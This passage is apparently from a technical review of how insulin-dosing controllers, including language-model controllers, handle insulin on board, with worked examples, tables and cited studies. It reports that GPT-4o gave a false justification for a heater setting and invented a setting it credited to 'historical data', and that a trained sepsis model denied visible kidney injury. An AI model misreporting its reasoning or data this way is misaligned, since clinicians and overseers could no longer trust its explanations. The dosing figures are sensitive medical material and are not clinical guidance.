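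Suppose someone with a reading of 150 mg/dL and 2 units on board is about to eat 50 grams of carbohydrate. The target is 120, the correction factor is 50 and the carbohydrate ratio is 10. The first calculator gives 5 units and the second gives 3.6. If the 2 units are left over from a correction, 3.6 is right, and 5 units would lower glucose towards 50. If they are covering an earlier snack that is still being digested, 5 units would leave glucose near 150 and 3.6 would leave it near 220. Neither formula has a term for food still being absorbed.

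The deduction also depends on which insulin the calculator counts. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* counts only boluses. Luo and Zhu's models gave no boluses and only changed the pump's rate. After two hours at the top rate, they would have delivered 18 units, and such a calculator would still have shown an IOB of zero.

Some calculations can leave out the term for earlier doses. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* does so because its simulated injections are far apart, but that reason doesn't apply to a controller that acts every few minutes.

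With a language model, the designer must also decide whether the model or separate code subtracts insulin on board (IOB). SweetBench puts IOB in the prompt and leaves the model to use it. Code could instead deduct IOB after the model chooses a dose, so the model can't skip this step. But if the model has already allowed for IOB, the code deducts it a second time and glucose stays high. A safer design has the model supply the inputs, such as a meal estimate, and the code do the whole calculation.

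Subtracting insulin on board can instead lead to too small a dose when recorded insulin never reached the body, as in the leaking-infusion episode. Suppose glucose is 300 mg/dL, the target is 120, the correction factor is 60 and the record shows 3 units on board. The correction is also 3 units, so the calculator recommends no more insulin. If only 15% of the recorded insulin got through, 0.45 units are active and the patient needs another 2.55. A controller could catch the fault by comparing the actual fall in glucose with the fall expected from the recorded doses. Three units should lower this person's glucose by 180 mg/dL over a few hours, so no fall in that time is a reason to check the equipment. Li and colleagues suggest that models should report their uncertainty and request measurements that can distinguish a delivery fault from a change in insulin needs.

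### Caps, lockouts and waiting times

A cap leaves the controller's calculation alone and limits the result. Sarkar's system, LLM-T1D, has a safety layer between the language model and the pump, with two main rules:

- **IOB cap:** The layer estimates active insulin, assuming exponential decay, and cuts any dose that would take the total above a limit set for the patient.
- **Falling-glucose lockout:** If glucose is near the low range (below 100 mg/dL, for example) and falling quickly (by more than 2 mg/dL a minute), the layer blocks everything except basal insulin.

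A separate check compares the dose with the model's explanation. If the explanation describes rapidly falling glucose but the dose is a large bolus, the system discards the answer, returns to a preset basal rate and alerts a person.

The next table shows the toy patient's results under different IOB caps, using the reactive controller that gives half of the apparent correction each hour. The last row shows the results for the controller that subtracts IOB.

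| Limit on IOB | Total insulin (units) | Glucose at hour 4 (mg/dL) | Lowest glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 3 units | 4.0 | 106 | 51 |
| 2 units | 3.6 | 123 | 69 |
| 1.4 units | 3.3 | 149 | 85 |
| None, IOB subtracted | 2.8 | 143 | 110 |

A 3-unit cap on insulin on board has no effect because the reactive controller never has more than about 2.5 units on board. A 1.4-unit cap prevents the low but is too tight for a patient who needs more insulin. If glucose started at 390 mg/dL, the capped controller would take about eight hours to bring it below 180, compared with four for the controller that subtracts insulin on board. The cap works like the spending limit in the beer game, which reduced the cost of over-ordering without correcting the orders.

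The lockout would not help the toy patient. The patient's glucose never falls faster than about 0.8 mg/dL a minute, and by the time it is below 100 the reactive controller has already stopped dosing. The lockout helps when a model gives insulin for no good reason while glucose is falling, which is a different error.

Enforcing a wait between doses requires even less information. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* limits each correction bolus to 2 units and requires more than 120 minutes between corrections. If the toy patient received full corrections under these two limits alone, the doses would be 2 and 1.8 units, and glucose would end at 60. That is much better than a full correction every hour, but two hours is too short a wait for insulin that acts for four. The actual system also forecasts glucose.

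### Forecasting each dose

Model predictive control accounts for earlier insulin by simulating its remaining effect. The controller first estimates the patient's current state, including active insulin and unabsorbed food. It then predicts how glucose would change under different doses and picks the dose with the best predicted course, usually penalising predicted lows more heavily than highs.

In the toy example, the reactive controller makes its mistake at hour 2, when glucose is 200 and 1.6 units are on board. A forecast for three possible doses looks like this:

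| Dose at hour 2 (units) | Glucose one hour later | Glucose four hours later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | 119 |
| 0.2 | 164 | 109 |
| 0.9 | 156 | 74 |

With a glucose target of 110, the largest dose looks best after one hour and worst after four. *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Basu, Kondrup and colleagues) reports that recent commercial systems look 1.5 to 4 hours ahead. A system that looks only 1.5 hours ahead misses much of a dose's effect.

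Basu and colleagues also point out that the models in these systems often don't adapt as the patient changes. They address this by starting a new patient's forecasting model from one trained on a virtual patient with a similar response to insulin, which made the dosing policy learn faster in simulation. A forecasting model can still predict everyday glucose well but misjudge the effect of an unusual dose, as Lee and colleagues found.

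### Giving a language model a simulator

A language model can also call a forecasting program as a tool. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, tested this on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Both treatments have delayed harms. Large volumes of fluid, for example, can restore blood pressure within hours but later fill the lungs or harm the kidneys.

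The team trained a simulator on hospital records from a data set of 20,092 intensive-care stays. Every four hours, a language model chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. In some tests, it could first try several combinations in the simulator and see the patient's predicted state four hours later. The team ran three general models on 725 recorded cases in three setups: alone, with the simulator, and with both the simulator and a short summary of treatment guidelines.

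| Model | Estimated value: alone | With simulator | With simulator and guidelines | Overdoses: alone | With simulator | With simulator and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.13 | 7.61 | 7.31 | 2.18% | 2.87% | 1.60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 4.05 | 4.49 | 2.58% | 2.60% | 1.16% |
| o3 | 8.32 | 8.78 | 9.46 | 1.57% | 1.72% | 0.24% |

The estimated value is a statistical estimate, based on past records, of how well patients would have done under the model's choices. With the simulator alone, it rose for two models and halved for the third, while all three overdosed slightly more often. Four people with emergency-medicine training checked 241 cases and found overdosing in 7 to 10% of cases under the models that had the simulator. Wu and colleagues attribute the overdosing to a greedy strategy, in which the models chose treatments for quick simulated improvements, such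 as a recovery in blood pressure, without accounting for the later risk. Choosing a dose from only the one-hour column of the toy forecast could lead to the same mistake.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three stages. It first learned to predict how patients would fare and to recommend single treatments. Next it imitated written examples of how to use the simulator, and finally it practised whole courses of treatment by reinforcement learning. Its estimated value rose from 7.79 to 10.01, and its overdosing rate fell from 2.13% to 0.14%. The rate of unsafe doses, whether too high or too low, fell from 2.75% to 1.09% after the first stage, 0.51% after the second and 0.22% after the third. More than half of that drop came before the model had used the simulator.

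The value estimates deserve little trust because they rank all three general models, even without the simulator, above the doctors who treated the patients (5.06). The safety figures are more convincing, but the example printed in the paper is worrying. The trained model starts a 76-year-old man on the highest level of fluid and continues at that level at hour 48, when his blood pressure and lactate are well controlled. By then his creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, has risen from 1.1 to 1.6, and his urine output has fallen from 600 to 185 millilitres per four hours. The model's reasoning at that step includes a statement that there is no sign of kidney injury, but no mention of the total fluid he has received.

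Forecasts did not automatically help in a physical experiment either. In *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), GPT-4o controlled the temperature of a half-metre greenhouse containing a heater, a fan and a live plant. The simplest prompt gave only the current, outside and target temperatures. Other versions let GPT-4o search records of earlier runs or try heater settings in a predictive model.

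All versions followed the target temperature. The versions with access to past records or to one of the predictive models had the lowest average errors, but some versions with forecasts still swung above and below the target. With a prompt to use the fan as little as possible, the forecasting versions made larger errors whenever the target fell.

One published example shows how a language model can misuse a good forecast. The target was 30°C, and the predictor gave 30.08°C for full heat and 28.93°C for 80% heat. GPT-4o chose 80%, and its explanation wrongly listed that setting as the closest to the target. The explanation also claimed that full heat might overshoot, which the forecast did not support. In another case, a database search failed, and the model made up a setting and attributed it to "historical data".

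The greenhouse is a mild test of cumulative error because the fan can remove excess heat, so a controller with no memory of its earlier heating can do reasonably well. Nothing can remove excess insulin, so asking the controller to use the fan less makes the task a little more like insulin dosing. The errors grew when it was asked to do this.

### Training on long-run outcomes

Reinforcement learning can change the policy itself. Training on the reward for the next step alone favors the extra 0.9 units at hour 2 in the toy example. If the program is instead trained on the total reward over several hours, the later low glucose counts against that dose, and the program learns to give less when earlier insulin is still active. It can learn this only if its input includes some sign of that insulin.

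The discount factor determines how much a later low counts, because it shrinks each reward according to how many steps away it is. Basu and colleagues use 0.99 with nine-minute steps, so a low four hours after a dose keeps about 76% of its weight. With the same factor and three-minute steps, it would keep only about 45%.

The reward also determines how much high glucose the program will allow to avoid a low. LLM-T1D's reward is 10 × (100 − risk) for each five-minute step, where the risk comes from the blood glucose risk formula, and −15,000, which Sarkar calls a catastrophic penalty, if glucose drops to 39 mg/dL or less. A perfect step earns 1,000 points and a step at 250 mg/dL earns about 776, so one such crash loses as many points as six hours at 250 (more if the run ends there). A step at 51 mg/dL, the toy controller's lowest point, loses slightly fewer points than a step at 250. Training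 with this reward therefore discourages crashes much more strongly than moderate overshoots.

Basu and colleagues' reward subtracts 100 points when glucose falls below 70 or rises above 200, so it penalizes lows no more than highs. It also subtracts a tenth of the squared dose. This discourages large single doses but not the accumulation of small ones, since the total penalty for four half-unit doses is a quarter of the penalty for one 2-unit dose.

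LLM-T1D learned from a G2P2C (glucose control by glucose prediction and planning) controller, a type published in 2024. *GUIDE* (2026) describes G2P2C as a prediction module combined with a planning controller, which infers meals from recent glucose and insulin data so that users don't have to announce them. Sarkar describes it as adding two steps to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning method that Luo and Zhu also used. The network must predict the next glucose value from its chosen dose, which pushes it to represent how insulin works. It also simulates about the next 30 minutes and adjusts its policy to avoid problems it predicts.

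A new dose has hardly begun to act after half an hour, so this planning can mainly catch lows that earlier doses are already causing. Avoiding lows several hours away depends on the long-run reward. Sarkar's controller also receives only the past hour of insulin data, so it has to infer older doses from the glucose trend.

Sarkar then distilled the policy into the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which learned to reproduce the trained controller's doses and explain them. A student trained by imitation can't learn to deduct insulin that its teacher overlooked, even if the amount is in its prompt. Small copying errors also lead to situations absent from the training data, a problem Sarkar raises about other imitation methods.

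The next table gives the published results. A failure means that glucose went below 40 or above 600 mg/dL.

| Controller | Meals announced? | Adults: time in range | Adults: failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus with carbohydrate-counting errors | Yes | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0% |
| Trained controller (PPO) | No | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
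| Qwen3 8B | No | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The language models failed less often than their teacher. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smoothed out extreme actions. The safety layer is at least as likely an explanation, and the paper gives no results without it. The basal-bolus controller, which knew about meals, still had the fewest failures.

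A more basic problem is that it is unclear whether the language models' scores came from the runs described in the text, which covered 100 random days for each of 20 virtual patients. The note under the table describes the figures as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites the 2024 G2P2C paper. Until someone reproduces the figures, they are weak evidence that distillation works.

### Patients unlike those in training

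A policy that learns to avoid low glucose in one patient may not avoid it in another. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms that limit harm as well as maximise reward during training. The controllers received insulin on board (IOB) as an input, and their reward used two-hour glucose predictions to reflect stacked doses. For each age group and type of diabetes, every algorithm trained on one virtual patient and then treated nine others for a week.

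Seven of the algorithms kept glucose in range 83 to 89% of the time in the training patient and 74 to 78% in the new ones, a drop of 8 to 13 percentage points for each algorithm. The eighth stayed under 40% in all patients. Training on a single patient makes this a harsh test, and the test runs were also longer than the training runs. A controller trained on many patients would probably have a smaller drop. Still, the result shows that access to IOB isn't enough when the same dose has a different effect in a new patient.

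Kwon and colleagues then added a "shield", a forecasting program that adapts to each patient's recent data. It predicts glucose over the next two hours for each of the policy's most likely doses, and makes a dose less likely to be chosen if glucose would fall below 80 mg/dL. This 10 mg/dL margin above the usual threshold of 70 protects the patient only if the forecast is too high by no more than 10 mg/dL. In type 1 diabetes, time in range rose by 3 to 8 percentage points for six algorithms and barely changed for the other two.

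A simpler shield with fixed limits on glucose and IOB often made control worse. Its strong corrections for high glucose overshot, the resulting low triggered extra food, and glucose swung back up. An unannounced meal can invalidate the forecasting shield's predictions, and that shield can't help if the policy proposes only bad doses.

### Dividing the work

Another approach gives the language model only part of the dosing decision. In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, Lops, Ramdan and colleagues combined a PPO controller that takes insulin on board (IOB) as an input with a small language model, Falcon-RW-1B, as an adviser. When the controller is uncertain, the adviser's suggestion counts for 60% of the dose. When the controller is confident, the system uses the controller's dose if the two agree and the average of their doses if they don't.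 Fixed rules then check the result.

The adviser is a reactive controller by design. Its training data paired each glucose reading with a dose of 0.05 × (glucose − 100) units plus random noise, with no deduction for earlier insulin. Yet in ten virtual adults, adding it raised time in range from 71.8% to 86.0% and cut time below 70 mg/dL from 5.3% to 2.4%.

A reactive part can evidently be useful when other parts limit its actions. Here the system stopped insulin below 90 mg/dL, limited how fast the rate could change and allowed the adviser one correction an hour. But one adult's time below 70 mg/dL rose from 0.3% to 11.3%. Lops and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the extra insulin the combined system gave (57 units a day, up from 50). The PPO controller was also a weak baseline, since it had trained for only 16 simulated days. An earlier project with the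 same simulator needed 16.5 simulated years of training per patient.

Li and colleagues tried a more conventional division of labor, in which Claude Opus 5.5 made its usual hourly decisions while a rule-based controller adjusted the basal rate at each new sensor reading. The controller can limit insulin stacking between the model's decisions by cutting basal insulin as soon as glucose starts to fall too fast, but it can't remove a bolus that has already been given.

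They ran each arrangement once for three days in each of three cases. The table shows COGI scores.

| Case | Model alone | Background controller alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping slow meals | 80.6 | 71.8 | 85.2 |
| Recovery from stress | 80.2 | 79.1 | 82.8 |
| Eating again after illness | 74.7 | 67.7 | 74.5 |

The combination beat the background controller every time and beat the model alone twice, mainly by increasing time in the target band. No run had any glucose below 70 mg/dL, so the test can't show whether the background controller prevents overdoses.

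### Memory and context

A language model can also learn about a patient without further training, by keeping notes. Li and colleagues tested this in six simulated set-ups, running each once for seven days under each of four conditions. When the program erased the notes every night, the average COGI score for the week was 71.1. The average rose to 74.4 when the program kept the notes, to 78.7 with the addition of a daily review that produced a plan for the next day, and to 79.0 with the further addition of feedback on how the plan had gone.

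The benefit of memory grew with experience, from less than two points on the first day (74.3 with memory and 72.6 without) to more than 12 on the seventh (86.3 and 73.9). Every condition again had a perfect low-glucose score. Memory reduced high glucose, probably by improving the model's estimate of how much insulin each person needed. That helps when the settings are wrong, but the test doesn't show that notes make a model better at counting the insulin it gave an hour ago.

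The last of these experiments compared more information with more frequent decisions. It tested two cases, a leaking infusion site and mixed exercise, with three levels of information and four decision intervals, and ran each of the 24 combinations once.

| Information | Leak: every 2 hours | Leak: every hour | Leak: every 15 minutes | Exercise: every 2 hours | Exercise: every hour | Exercise: every 15 minutes |
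|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices and own records | 51.6 | 55.2 | 62.1 | 81.6 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| Plus meals | 56.0 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| Plus written remarks | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 94.4 | 97.9 | 98.8 |

Giving the model more information helped far more than having it decide more often. With hourly decisions, the fullest information added 43 points in the leak case and 16 in the exercise case. Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every hour used about four times as much model input. In the leak case, nearly all of the gain came from the written remarks, which may have pointed the model to the fault. If so, the result shows that a model can deal with a leak once told about it, which is much easier than finding one.

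The intervals also give a rough check for reactive dosing, since a strongly reactive controller should do worse when it makes decisions more often. In the exercise case, the model's scores rose slightly with more frequent decisions. The leak case can't be used for this check because most of the insulin never reached the patient.

### What each remedy needs and costs

| Remedy | What it has to know | Cost in prolonged high glucose | Part of the error it addresses |
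|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting IOB | Full dose record, duration of action, correction factor | Small, unless insulin leaks or earlier food is still arriving | Leaving earlier doses out of the calculation |
| IOB cap | Dose record and a suitable limit | Grows as the limit tightens | Size of the overdose |
| Waiting time | Time of the last dose | High when one dose is too small | Number of overlapping doses |
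| Forecasting | Current state and an accurate model of insulin's effect | Small with a good model | Delayed effects of each dose |
| Long-run training | A realistic simulator and signs of earlier insulin | Depends on how the reward weighs highs against lows | The rule that turns information into a dose |
| Background controller | Sensor readings and dose record | None apparent in three cases | Changes between the model's decisions |
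| Notes and daily review | Several days of responses | Reduced it in six set-ups | Wrong settings for the patient |
| Fuller context | Reports of meals, exercise and faults | Unclear, since the published figures are overall scores only | Wrong explanations for a reading |

Subtracting IOB from the calculated dose is the most direct remedy and the easiest to check, since a tester can change the IOB figure and see whether the dose changes by the right amount. It also makes a wrong correction factor less dangerous, as the toy example with exercise showed. Its main weakness is that it depends on an accurate dose record, as do an IOB cap and most forecasts. Combining several of these remedies therefore doesn't protect against a leak unless at least one part of the system compares the record with the patient's actual response.

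Most of the remedies also require a permanent system with a sensor and a stored dose history. A parent who types a single reading into a chatbot has neither. The waiting rule still works in that case because it needs only the time of the last dose, which the chatbot can ask for.
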